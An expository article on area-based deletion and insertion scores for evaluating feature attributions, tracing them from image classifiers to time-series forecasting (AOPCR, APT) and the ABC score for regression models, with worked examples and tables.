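# Area-between-curves scores for feature attributions in regression models

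## Deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, showing how much that input contributed to one prediction. For example, if a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area, its number of bedrooms and whether the building has a lift, the attribution for one house might assign most of the price to the floor area and subtract a small amount for the missing lift. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and people usually draw the attribution as a heatmap over the image.

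Deletion and insertion tests grade feature attributions. They change the inputs one at a time, in the attribution's order of importance, and record the model's output after each change. If the attribution identifies the important inputs, the output should change early and fast, and the area under the resulting curve summarizes this in a single score. Researchers designed the tests for image classifiers and later applied them to regression models, which output a continuous number such as a price. The procedure is simple, but it is harder to say what a given area means and which other areas it can fairly be compared with.

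### Attributions and reference points

Asking how much the floor area contributed makes no sense until someone adds "compared with what". The house or photograph whose prediction needs explaining is the target point, written x. The input that serves as its comparison is the reference point, written x'. For a house, x' might be another house on the market; for a photograph it is often an all-black image or a blurred copy. Most attribution methods then share out the gap between the two predictions among the n features:

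φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x')

Here f is the model and φᵢ is the number for feature i. To find the shares, many methods run the model on hybrid inputs, which take some feature values from x and the rest from x'. A photograph with its left half painted black is a hybrid of the photograph and a black image. The deletion and insertion tests also run the model on hybrids, including some unlike anything in the training data.

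Experiments with these tests often use the same few attribution methods. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average change in the model's output when feature i switches from its reference value to its target value, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. An exact calculation needs the model's output on all 2ⁿ hybrids, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP estimates the same values with less computation. It runs the model on a sample of hybrids and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with one coefficient per feature. If the sample included every hybrid, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values. LIME also fits a linear model to altered copies of x, but it gives more weight to the copies closest to x, and its coefficients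 generally differ from Shapley values.

The other methods work from the model's slopes or its inner layers. The plain gradient is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves a little. Input times gradient multiplies that by xᵢ. Both depend only on the immediate surroundings of x, which can mislead badly. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is about 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients gets round this by adding up the gradient along the whole straight path from x' to x:

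IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x' + t(x − x')) dt

In the example it returns the full 0.993. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on x with its activation on x' and carries the differences back through the network to the inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards, splitting the output f(x) among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn while keeping every layer's total the same.

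These methods give different answers, and there is no known correct answer to check them against. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign ½ to each input, while the plain gradient assigns 1 to each. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, integrated gradients assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. All of these results are correct, because each calculation measures something slightly different. The methods also disagree widely on real models. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

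Feature attributions usually have no ground truth to check them against. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, relay one explanation, which is that working back from an effect to its causes is harder than working forward from a cause to its effects. Human judgement is not a reliable substitute. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relied on the road, a correct heatmap highlights the road, but a person grading it against a hand-drawn box around the car would mark it down. Researchers can sometimes create a ground truth, for instance by planting a giveaway word in training texts and verifying that the trained model uses it. Otherwise they have to experiment on the model itself.

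### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, took an earlier test that flipped single pixels in binary images and extended it to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the blocks by the heatmap, most relevant first. They recorded the classifier's score f for the class it had predicted. Then they overwrote the top block with random noise and recorded the score again, did the same to the second block, and so on for L steps. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k steps, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

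AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, …, L

averaged over all the images in a data set. A high value means that the score dropped early. For a single image the formula is just the starting score minus the average height of the curve, so ranking heatmaps by the area over the curve or by the area under it comes to the same thing.

Samek and colleagues used noise so that a region would count as relevant if arbitrary changes to it lowered the score, not just one specialised kind of removal. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the top of the ranking and not the order of the background regions. To reduce random variation from the noise, they repeated the process ten times, on 5,040 images from each of three data sets.

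Layer-wise relevance propagation scored higher than gradient heatmaps and deconvolution on all three image sets. Gradient heatmaps scored below a random ordering of the blocks on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, but with the same network they initially scored above it on MIT Places, another scene collection. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained on MIT Places, which makes its gradients unreliable on the less familiar SUN397 photographs. The other two methods had a much smaller lead over a random order on the two scene collections than on ImageNet, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. When the group followed a network through its training, AOPC changed along with the network's accuracy. An AOPC value therefore depends on the classifier and the images as well as the heatmap, and can be interpreted only by comparison with the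 value for a random order on the same network and images.

### The RISE deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the deletion and insertion tests to evaluate RISE, their attribution method, which estimates a pixel's importance from the classifier's outputs on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image. Like Samek's, these tests change parts of the image in order of importance, but they produce a separate curve and score for each image and continue until every pixel has changed.

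The deletion test starts from the photograph and records the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the class in question. It then sets pixels to zero, most important first, in batches of a fixed size, and records the confidence after each batch until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of confidence against the share of pixels removed, from 0 to 1, and a low score is good. This is not the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy that is also abbreviated AUC. The insertion test, where a high AUC is good, starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, most important first, until the photograph is complete.

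The insertion test starts from a blurred canvas, while the deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour. If pixels are restored on a plain canvas and the patch happens to be oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges to cause such errors. Petsiuk and colleagues add that they adopted blurring because it gives higher insertion scores for all methods. Blurring works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so its confidence hardly falls.

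Their ImageNet results cover the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. Besides RISE and LIME, they scored Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients at a late layer of the network, and a sliding-window method, which covers one square of the image at a time.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
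| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |

RISE has the best score in every column. Petsiuk and colleagues also remark that the scores are better for ResNet50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier. This is true for insertion, but every method has a lower (better) deletion score on VGG16. A likely reason is that a less confident classifier's deletion curve starts lower and so has less area under it, whatever the heatmap looks like. Scores from different networks therefore should not be ranked together, even when the images and procedure are the same.

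### Reading an area as a share of pixels

If the confidence in a deletion test stays at 1 until 27% of the pixels are gone and then drops to 0, the AUC is 0.27, the width of the rectangle under the curve. More generally, if the curve starts at 1, ends at 0 and never rises, the AUC is the share of pixels gone when the confidence drops through a given level, averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. This average equals the area because it adds up the same region in horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. For the corresponding insertion curve, the average share of pixels needed to bring the confidence back is 1 minus the AUC.

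For a photograph of an albatross, Hama and colleagues report a deletion AUC of 0.27, which they interpret as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely fails to recognize the bird. "Completely" is a little strong, because if the confidence fell in a straight line from 1 to zero, an area of 0.27 would mean that it reached zero after 54% of the pixels were removed. The 27% figure is fine as a rough average.

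That number used a black reference. Hama and colleagues then ran the tests on the albatross with three other references:

| Reference image | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.270 | 0.201 |
| White | 0.366 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.663 | 0.187 |
| Blurred | 0.981 | 0.740 |

Every row uses the same photograph and the same network, the ImageNet classifier EfficientNet-B0. The heatmap came from integrated gradients averaged over 300 images of random noise, so it does not depend on the reference in the test. The variation from 0.270 to 0.981 comes entirely from what replaces the deleted pixels.

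The blurred row has the most extreme deletion score, 0.981. Because confidence cannot exceed 1, it must stay above 0.8 for at least nine-tenths of the run to average that much. Blurring pixels therefore removed very little of what the classifier was using, and the score cannot be read as a share of pixels, since that would mean the albatross is spread over 98% of the image. The blurred reference also gives by far the best insertion score, presumably because the run begins with a recognisable bird. Following the RISE recipe, which uses the blurred reference for insertion and the black one for deletion, would mean reporting only the best score from each column.

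*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC, so that higher is better. When both tests share a reference, a random pixel order gives a difference of zero on average, because an insertion run read backwards is a deletion run in the reverse order, and the reverse of a random order is also random. The albatross differences are all negative, from −0.07 with the black reference to −0.48 with the mean. The heatmap therefore does worse than the average random order under every reference, even though it puts its greatest weight on the bird's eye and beak, where most people would look for the evidence. One photograph is not enough to reject a method, but this result is a reason not to treat a score of 0.27 on its own as good.

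A shift in level does not always move all methods together, so it can change their ranking. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, two attribution methods consistently led the deletion test, but their order depended on how the test replaced the deleted regions. The choice between deletion and insertion can also favor some methods over others. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp, concentrated heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion, and prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image.

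The tests are still widely used despite these problems. The catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists more than seventy papers that perturb features in order in some way, and *MorphoSHAP* (2026) still describes insertion and deletion as the standard metrics. Sarpong and Commey, whose July 2026 survey sorts attribution methods by their underlying assumptions, treat the curves as a standard tool for images and list them among the usual evaluations for tabular data. Their table of metrics gives "strong baseline dependence" as the main limitation of insertion and deletion AUC, where "baseline" means the reference. In their checklist for published studies, they therefore ask authors to state the reference as well as the score. Hama and colleagues hold that a good rule for choosing references, which they call a policy, depends on the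 scientific question and on the model's strengths and weaknesses.

### What the tests take from classification

Insertion and deletion scores can be interpreted because a classifier's output is a probability, which lies between 0 and 1. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) can therefore state that the scores lie in the same range. A predicted house price has no upper limit, and the area under a curve of prices is an amount of money, so its size depends on the currency.

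A black or grey image also gets near-zero confidence for almost any class, so the curve can fall close to zero. The blurred albatross is a case where this fails. Such cases are normal in regression. Hama and colleagues note that neither f(x) nor f(x') is generally near zero, and that the reference may be a real observation with an ordinary prediction. If a curve runs from a price of 80 down to 70, nearly all the area beneath it lies below 70 and would be there for any attribution, so their version for regression measures from a straight line between the end points. Even when the two predictions are equal, it may be worth knowing which features raised the price and which lowered it.

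Features that push a regression model's prediction in opposite directions make the curve bumpier. Destroying parts of a bird in an image usually lowers the classifier's confidence that a bird is there, though not always, and some papers in the DFKI catalogue check whether their curves are monotone. But replacing one house's features with another's can send the predicted price well above the predictions for both houses and then below them, depending on the order of replacement.

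For a classifier, more confidence in the predicted class means more support for the decision, so a fall in confidence after deletion counts in the attribution's favour. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) restrict their analysis of AOPC, insertion AUC and six other criteria to outputs with this kind of built-in direction. They note that extending such criteria to other regression settings would first require specifying which changes in the output count in favour of the explanation.

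## The first version for regression: time-series forecasts, 2020

The first scores of this kind for regression came from forecasting. In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) started from two measures that Nguyen had used on text classifiers in 2018: the area over the perturbation curve, and the switching point, which is the percentage of features a tester has to delete before the classifier changes its predicted class. Neither measure carries over directly to a model that forecasts sales, because there is no obvious way to delete a value from a time series and a sales figure has no class to switch to.

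A forecasting model of this kind takes as input a table with a row for each feature and a column for each time step in a recent window. The table for Rossmann, a drug store chain, covers ten features (sales, number of customers, day of the week and so on) over 30 days, so it has 300 cells. An attribution gives each cell its own number, so the number of customers yesterday and the number last Tuesday are separate inputs. The model outputs a forecast for each of the next 12 time steps.

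### Removing a value from a time series

The procedure from the image tests needs adapting for time series. In those tests a black pixel can represent a missing one, but a zero in a sales record is a real observation that the shop sold nothing that day, and a model may react to it strongly. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) had already warned that a zero could indicate an anomaly in a time series.

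Ozyegen and colleagues also point out that if zero means "removed", removing a cell that really contains zero changes nothing, so any attribution method that works by removal will assign that cell no contribution. For example, a day without a promotion, coded as 0, might lower the forecast a good deal and still receive an attribution of zero. Adding random noise instead is also a problem, because it puts extra peaks and slopes into the series, and forecasting models often rely on such features.

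In the test, they replaced each removed cell with a value drawn at random from that feature's distribution in the data. The reference is therefore a distribution, and each draw from it gives a slightly different forecast, so the score uses the average forecast over many draws.

### The AOPCR score

They called the first score the area over the perturbation curve for regression, or AOPCR. Write F_τ(X) for the forecast τ steps ahead from the window X, and X⁽ᵏ⁾ for the same window after random values have replaced the k top-ranked cells. For one forecast step,

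AOPCR_τ = 1/K × Σₖ [F_τ(X) − E F_τ(X⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 1, …, K

where E is the average over the random draws. The full score is the average of AOPCR_τ over all the forecast steps. It is an average fall in the forecast, in the forecast's own units. If a forecast of 100 falls to 95, 90 and 88 as the top three cells go, the falls are 5, 10 and 12 and the score is 9.

The sum above gives more weight to early falls in the forecast. If the i-th replacement lowers the forecast by a further dᵢ, the sum equals Σ dᵢ × (K − i + 1)/K, so the first cell's effect counts in full and the last cell's is multiplied by 1/K. Two attributions that pick the same K cells can therefore get different scores if they rank them differently.

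Ozyegen and colleagues set K to 10. They describe the choice as arbitrary, but they had reason to avoid very small values, which made the scores too sensitive. Ten cells are about 3% of the Rossmann window and about 1% of the window in their other data set, hourly electricity consumption, which has 1,008 cells (six features over 168 hours). AOPCR therefore evaluates only the very top of a ranking, and it measures every fall from the original forecast. ABC, the 2022 score, continues until every feature has changed and measures from a sloping line.

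The random draws add noise to the score, so Ozyegen and colleagues kept sampling until the margin of error was under 0.05% at 95% confidence, assuming a normal distribution. They checked this separately for each forecast step, because the important cells for tomorrow's forecast may differ from those for a forecast further ahead, and averaged over the steps only when all had passed. For users who care most about the near future, they also suggested a variant that multiplies the score for step τ by γ^(τ−1), with γ between 0 and 1. Their formula still divides the sum by the full number of steps, so a smaller γ shrinks positive scores for every method, and scores with different γ are not comparable.

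Attributions for a forecast can be positive or negative, so the test can run in two orders. In the positive order, the tester first removes the cells thought to raise the forecast most. The forecast should fall, so a good AOPCR is a large positive number. In the negative order, the tester first removes the cells thought to lower the forecast most. The forecast should rise, so a good AOPCR is far below zero.

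The caption of the 2020 results table contradicts this. In it, Ozyegen and colleagues wrote that a lower percentage means higher fidelity, which can be true only of the negative order. In the positive order, it would make a random ranking better than almost everything else in the table, but they conclude in the text that random rankings did worst throughout. AOPCR is also not a percentage. The same sentence appears above the table for their second score, where it is correct, so it was probably copied by mistake.

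### The ablation percentage threshold

Their second score, the ablation percentage threshold (APT), replaces the class switch with a fixed distance. The tester removes cells in order until the forecast has moved by a chosen factor α, which Ozyegen and colleagues set at 10%, and records the share of cells removed. A low APT is good because it means that removing a few top-ranked cells was enough to move the forecast that far. If the forecast has not moved far enough after every cell is removed, the score is 100%.

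The definition in words is clear, but the formula printed beside it works only for falls. It looks for the smallest k such that

F_τ(X) × (1 + α) > F_τ(X⁽ᵏ⁾)

With α = −0.1 and a positive forecast, the condition first holds when the forecast drops below 90% of its original value, as intended. With α = +0.1, it holds before anyone has removed a cell, because the original forecast is already below 110% of itself, so the test would nearly always stop at the first cell. Detecting a rise requires reversing the inequality. The published scores for the negative order are much larger than the printed formula would give, so the experiments presumably used the definition given in words. The formula also divides k by the number of features, but the denominator must be the number of cells, because the electricity results include a score of 0.130 and dividing by six features could never give less than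 0.167.

A 10% threshold also requires a much larger absolute change in a high forecast than in one close to zero, so two series may get different APT scores even when their attributions are equally good.

### Results on electricity and drug store sales

Ozyegen and colleagues trained three models on 100 randomly chosen series from each data set. The simplest was a time delay neural network (TDNN), a feedforward network with two hidden layers. The second was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the window one step at a time. The third was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. The trees forecast best and the TDNN clearly worst. On the electricity data, the trees' error was 4.6% of the data's range, compared with 16.0% for the TDNN.

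They compared four ways of ranking the cells. Omission replaces one cell with a mean value and takes the change in the forecast as that cell's importance. Global omission uses the mean of the whole series, local omission the mean of the current window. SHAP here stands for two fast ways of approximating Shapley values, one for neural networks and one for trees. The fourth ranking was random. These are the results for the LSTM on electricity:

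| Ranking | AOPCR, positive order | AOPCR, negative order | APT, positive order | APT, negative order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.114 | −0.142 | 0.141 | 0.130 |
| Global omission | 0.086 | −0.138 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| Local omission | 0.069 | −0.079 | 0.132 | 0.177 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.523 | 0.508 |

The rescaled target runs from 0 to 1, so SHAP's score of 0.114 means that the forecast fell by an average of about 11% of that range as its top ten cells were removed. The random score is near zero because ten random cells out of a thousand seldom include an important one, and because the falls and rises cancel over many forecasts.

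SHAP leads on AOPCR in both directions, but global omission leads on APT in both. The scores also disagreed for the LSTM on the Rossmann data, where SHAP had the better AOPCR in the positive order (0.095 against 0.085) but the worse APT (0.117 against 0.093). Ozyegen and colleagues explain that AOPCR evaluates the top few features, while APT covers a larger share of the ranking. They recommend AOPCR for evaluating a set number of top features and APT for a more general view.

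The ceiling on APT may also matter. An average of 0.13 could mean that the forecast usually moves by 10% after about 130 cells. It could also mean that the forecast usually moves that far after a handful of cells, but in about one case in eight never does and scores 100%. The large AOPCR values make the second reading plausible, since ten cells were enough to shift the LSTM's forecast by a tenth of the range on average. In that case, the APT ranking depends heavily on the minority of forecasts that never move enough. The results tables contain only averages, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how meaningful a gap of 0.011 is.

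For the decision trees, SHAP had the best score on both measures, both data sets and both orders. Ozyegen and colleagues attribute SHAP's general lead to its accounting for interactions between features, which omission cannot do because it removes one cell at a time.

The TDNN results are harder to interpret. On the electricity data, no ranking moved the TDNN's forecast by more than 0.006 in either direction, and SHAP scored only 0.00055 in the positive order. Ozyegen and colleagues conclude that omission fails to explain this model. But the random ranking had an APT of 0.991 in the positive order, so even replacing the whole window hardly ever lowered the forecast by 10%. If a model barely responds to its inputs, every attribution will have a low AOPCR. As with the image scores, a higher value on another model therefore need not mean a better attribution. The conclusion about omission is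 better supported on the Rossmann data, where SHAP scored 0.037 on the same kind of network and global omission only 0.003.

### Signed and absolute changes

AOPCR keeps the sign of each change, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose removing one cell changes a forecast from 100 to 80, and removing a second cell as well changes it to 120. The falls from the original forecast are 20 and −20, so AOPCR is 0, the same as if neither cell affected the forecast, even though the average absolute change is 20. Changes can also cancel between forecast steps, if removing a cell lowers tomorrow's forecast and raises the next day's by the same amount.

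Whether this is a flaw depends on the attribution. In the example, the second cell was supposed to be holding the forecast up, but removing it raised the forecast by 40. If the attribution is meant to show direction, that is an error, and the signed score correctly penalises it. The absolute change is a fairer test for attributions that only rank cells by how much they matter.

Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, chose the absolute version, although they attribute their definition of AOPCR to Ozyegen and colleagues. They replace the signed difference with the mean absolute error between the original forecast and the new one, and do not use the true outcome. This suits their own attribution method, also called WinTSR, which produces only unsigned numbers. For each time step in the window, the method masks all the features at that step and records the absolute change in the output. It then masks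 each cell individually and multiplies the resulting absolute change by the change for that cell's time step.

They also varied the amount removed, replacing the top 5%, 7.5%, 10% and 15% of cells with random values from a normal distribution and averaging the four changes. They call this average comprehensiveness, and higher is better. For a companion score, sufficiency, they masked everything except those top cells. A small change is better here because it means the top cells nearly reproduce the forecast by themselves.

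Islam and Fox tested eleven attribution methods on five recent forecasting models, which used 96 hours of electricity or road traffic data to predict the next 24 hours. WinTSR had the best average rank on both data sets. The results for integrated gradients show why they wanted two scores. On electricity with iTransformer, their most accurate model, integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness (16.1, against 12.7 for WinTSR) but also the worst sufficiency (24.8, against 14.5). Removing the cells it ranked highest changed the forecast the most, but those cells alone reproduced the forecast poorly.

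The benchmark favors methods that mask inputs over methods that use gradients. WinTSR ranks cells by masking them with random values and measuring the absolute change, which is almost exactly what the test does. Feature ablation, a simpler method that also masks inputs and measures the change, came second on both data sets.

A drawback of taking absolute values is that a random order no longer scores about zero, because any removal that changes the forecast adds to the total, whether the forecast rises or falls. The comparison by Islam and Fox includes no random ranking, so a comprehensiveness of 3.9, the lowest in the iTransformer electricity results, could be better or worse than chance. Absolute values also change what the score measures when features are replaced at random. If today's temperature is average, replacing it with random temperatures will raise a forecast about as often as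 it lowers it, so the signed average is near zero. The absolute average can still be large, because it measures how strongly the model reacts to temperature in general more than how much today's temperature contributed to today's forecast.

Ayanlade, Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) later used the absolute version of AOPCR in *Transformer model to determine spatio-temporal relationships of variables* to compare explanations of a model that predicts soybean yields from weather, location and ancestry. They masked between 5% and 25% of the inputs and computed the score twice, once with the mean absolute error and once with the mean squared error. The two scores cannot be compared with each other, because squaring gives extra weight to a few large changes and puts the score in squared units.

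Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, also tracked the size of the change, without using the name AOPCR. Kechyn dealt with the missing zero by reporting the gap between the attribution's curve and a random one. Over 30 series from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, the average gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both well beyond what chance would produce. The gaps varied a lot between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they were roughly normally distributed, the attribution did no better than a random order on about a fifth of the series for deletion and over a quarter for insertion. Kechyn therefore limits the claim to the series as a group.

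A third option is to score the loss of accuracy. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) masked cells with their training means and recorded how much the squared error against the true outcome grew, as a share of the growth when every cell is masked. This score can miss changes in the forecast. If the true value is 100 and masking a cell moves the forecast from 90 to 110, the squared error is 100 before and after, so the cell appears irrelevant although the forecast moved by 20. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their method as a retrospective attribution of error, not an explanation of why the model made a given forecast.

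### A different AOPCR in classification

Papers on time-series classification use the same acronym for a different score. In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), it stands for "Area Over The Perturbation Curve to Random", so the R does not stand for regression. This score compares an attribution with a random order, and a negative value, such as the −4.02 for SHAP on one of the paper's networks, means that the attribution did worse than random. In the regression version, however, a negative value is the desired result for the negative order.

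*Sea-Net* (2026) follows the classification usage, but its formula contains no random order. The formula averages the drop in the predicted class's logit, which is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability. Logits have no fixed range, so two models can get AOPCR values on different scales, however good their rankings are. *Sea-Net* therefore bases its interpretability claims on another measure, which compares each ranking with the known location of the signal.

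## The area between the curve and a straight line, 2022

In 2022 Hama and colleagues proposed the area between the curves (ABC), a score for regression models in general. Unlike AOPCR, it covers the whole ranking, and it measures from a straight line joining the first and last predictions.

Because regression differs from image classification, the score has to meet several requirements. It cannot measure from zero, and when both points are real observations, it should not depend on which one the tester calls the reference. It also has to reward an attribution for finding the features that lower the prediction as well as those that raise it, and to work even when the two predictions are equal.

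### Two orders between the same two points

Suppose a model values home x at 100 and home x' at 120, in thousands of dollars. Home x' has more floor area, which adds 30 to the prediction, and a lift, which adds 10, but it is farther from the station, which subtracts 20. Suppose the model is additive, meaning that changing a feature has the same effect whichever other features have already changed.

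For this test, an attribution must estimate how the prediction changes when each feature moves from its value in x to its value in x'. These estimates divide f(x') − f(x) among the features. Shapley values and integrated gradients, as defined earlier, divide f(x) − f(x') instead, so their signs need reversing before the features are sorted. Otherwise the tester will swap the insertion and deletion curves.

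The insertion curve starts at x and changes the features in order of attribution, from the one that should raise the output most to the one that should lower it most. If the attribution is correct for the two homes, the order is floor area, lift, station, and the predictions are 100, 130, 140 and 120. The deletion curve also starts at x but changes the features in the opposite order, so its predictions are 100, 80, 90 and 120. A good attribution produces an insertion curve that bulges upwards and a deletion curve that sags.

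Both runs move values from x' into x, so neither deletes anything. Hama and colleagues explain the name "deletion" by analogy with images, since that run first removes the information that seems to keep the output high. The insertion run corresponds to the RISE insertion test in reverse, which starts at the photograph and first replaces the pixels that help least. If the reference is the same, the insertion run and the reversed RISE test pass through the same hybrids.

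Hama and colleagues also considered choosing the order of the features by comparing the predictions at the two end points. A run towards a higher prediction would count as insertion and start with the features that raise the output, while a run towards a lower one would count as deletion and start with those that lower it. Image tests fit this pattern because a model is nearly always more confident about a photograph than about a black square. The researchers rejected the rule for regression because it leaves the order undefined when f(x) = f(x') and treats nearly identical cases very differently.

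To see the second problem, suppose x is the home with the lift, so the effects are +30, −10 and −20 and the model predicts 100 for both homes. If a tiny change in the model raised the prediction for x' to 100.1, the run would begin with the floor area and climb to 130. If it lowered the prediction to 99.9, the run would begin with the station and drop to 80. Always drawing both curves avoids this jump.

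### From the sum of predictions to ABC

With n features, each curve consists of n + 1 predictions. Hama and colleagues define the AUC as their sum:

AUC = f(x⁽⁰⁾) + f(x⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here x⁽ʲ⁾ is the hybrid after j changes, so x⁽⁰⁾ is x and x⁽ⁿ⁾ is x'. The matching quantity for the straight line is the number of points times the line's average height, which is (n + 1)/2 × (f(x) + f(x')). ABC is the difference:

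ABC = AUC − (n + 1)/2 × (f(x) + f(x'))

For the deletion curve, ABC' is the line's sum minus the curve's, so that a higher score is better in both tests. For the two homes, in the original version of the example:

| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion curve | 100 | 130 | 140 | 120 | 490 |
| Straight line | 100 | 106.7 | 113.3 | 120 | 440 |
| Deletion curve | 100 | 80 | 90 | 120 | 390 |

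ABC is 490 − 440 = 50, and ABC' is 440 − 390 = 50. Both areas are signed, so any stretch where the insertion curve falls below the line reduces ABC. The two curves share their end points, so together they need only 2n predictions. The features can be categorical or numerical because the test only swaps one value for another.

ABC is the area between two lines on a graph, even though its formula only adds up predictions. The AUC is a sum of the heights of the points, and joining those points with line segments gives a row of trapezoids whose total area is the AUC minus half of f(x) + f(x'). In the example, that is 490 − 110 = 380. Subtracting the same 110 from the straight line's total of 440 gives 330, so the difference is still 50.

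Swapping x and x' also leaves the score unchanged. Every effect changes sign on the way from x' to x, so the features come up in reverse order and the run passes through the same hybrids backwards, giving 120, 140, 130 and 100, which again sum to 490. This requires that swapping the points change only the sign of each attribution, as it does for Shapley values and integrated gradients. The plain gradient depends on the slope at a single point, so recomputing it at x' may rank the features differently and give a different score.

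For a given pair of points, the area under the line is the same for every attribution, so ABC and the insertion AUC always agree on which of two methods did better on the same pairs. Subtracting that area is useful because it makes a score of zero correspond to the straight line. An AUC of 490 is hard to interpret without knowing that the line accounts for 440 of it.

Adding the two scores cancels the straight line. ABC + ABC' is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, here 490 − 390 = 100, which is the area between the two curves. Because these curves can be asymmetrical, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) used this sum in *XpertAI*, a method that explains regression models separately for different ranges of output. They also remarked that researchers had paid little attention to evaluating attributions for regression, and cited the ABC work as a notable exception.

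### The formula for additive models

In an additive model, the score depends only on the features' effects and their places in the order. Write eⱼ for the effect of the feature in place j. Its change shows up in the prediction at step j and in every later one, which makes n − j + 1 predictions in all, so

AUC = (n + 1) f(x) + Σⱼ (n − j + 1) eⱼ

The line ends at f(x') = f(x) + Σⱼ eⱼ, so its sum is (n + 1) f(x) + (n + 1)/2 × Σⱼ eⱼ. Subtracting removes f(x) altogether:

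ABC = Σⱼ ((n + 1)/2 − j) eⱼ

With three features the weights are 1, 0 and −1, and the two homes give 30 + 0 + 20 = 50. Adding 500 to every prediction would not change the score, so it is not a problem if the curves never come near zero. AOPCR's weights are all positive, but here features in the second half of the order have negative weights. The score therefore falls when an attribution places a large positive effect late in the order and rises when it places a large negative effect there.

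The score is highest when the effects are ordered from largest to smallest. The weight falls by exactly 1 from one place to the next, so putting an effect a immediately before an effect b, instead of immediately after it, adds a − b to the score. If a is smaller than b, swapping them raises the score. Any unsorted order contains at least one such pair, so only the sorted order, or one that differs from it by ties, has the maximum score.

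In the sentence after the additive formula, Hama and colleagues mistakenly recommend sorting features by decreasing fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x'ⱼ), where fⱼ is feature j's term in the model. This is the effect with its sign reversed. Sorting this way puts the station first and the floor area last, which gives the insertion test a score of −50, the lowest possible. The journal version contains the same mistake, although they state the order correctly earlier in that article.

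Sorting gives the largest total area and an insertion curve at least as high as every other curve at every step. After one change, no other feature would have given a prediction higher than 130, and after two changes, no other pair would have given one higher than 140. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* gives the general condition for this, in terms of its own score for the features kept. If the best set of k features is always contained in the best set of k + 1, the order with the largest AUC also picks out the best set of every size. Additive models satisfy this condition. When a model does not, the order with the largest total area can still have a lower curve than another order at some step.

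The formula also explains why each of the two homes has the same score for insertion and deletion. Reversing an order turns each weight into its negative, so the deletion order has a signed area of −50 above the line. ABC' counts area below the line, so it is +50. ABC' therefore equals ABC for any additive model and any attribution, right or wrong, and the deletion test adds no information. A difference between the two scores is a sign of interactions, in which the effect of changing two features together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

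### Zero and negative scores

With three features there are only six possible orders, so it is easy to list everything an attribution could have scored on the two homes:

| Order of effects | Predictions | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| +30, +10, −20 | 100, 130, 140, 120 | 50 |
| +10, +30, −20 | 100, 110, 140, 120 | 30 |
| +30, −20, +10 | 100, 130, 110, 120 | 20 |
| +10, −20, +30 | 100, 110, 90, 120 | −20 |
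| −20, +30, +10 | 100, 80, 110, 120 | −30 |
| −20, +10, +30 | 100, 80, 90, 120 | −50 |

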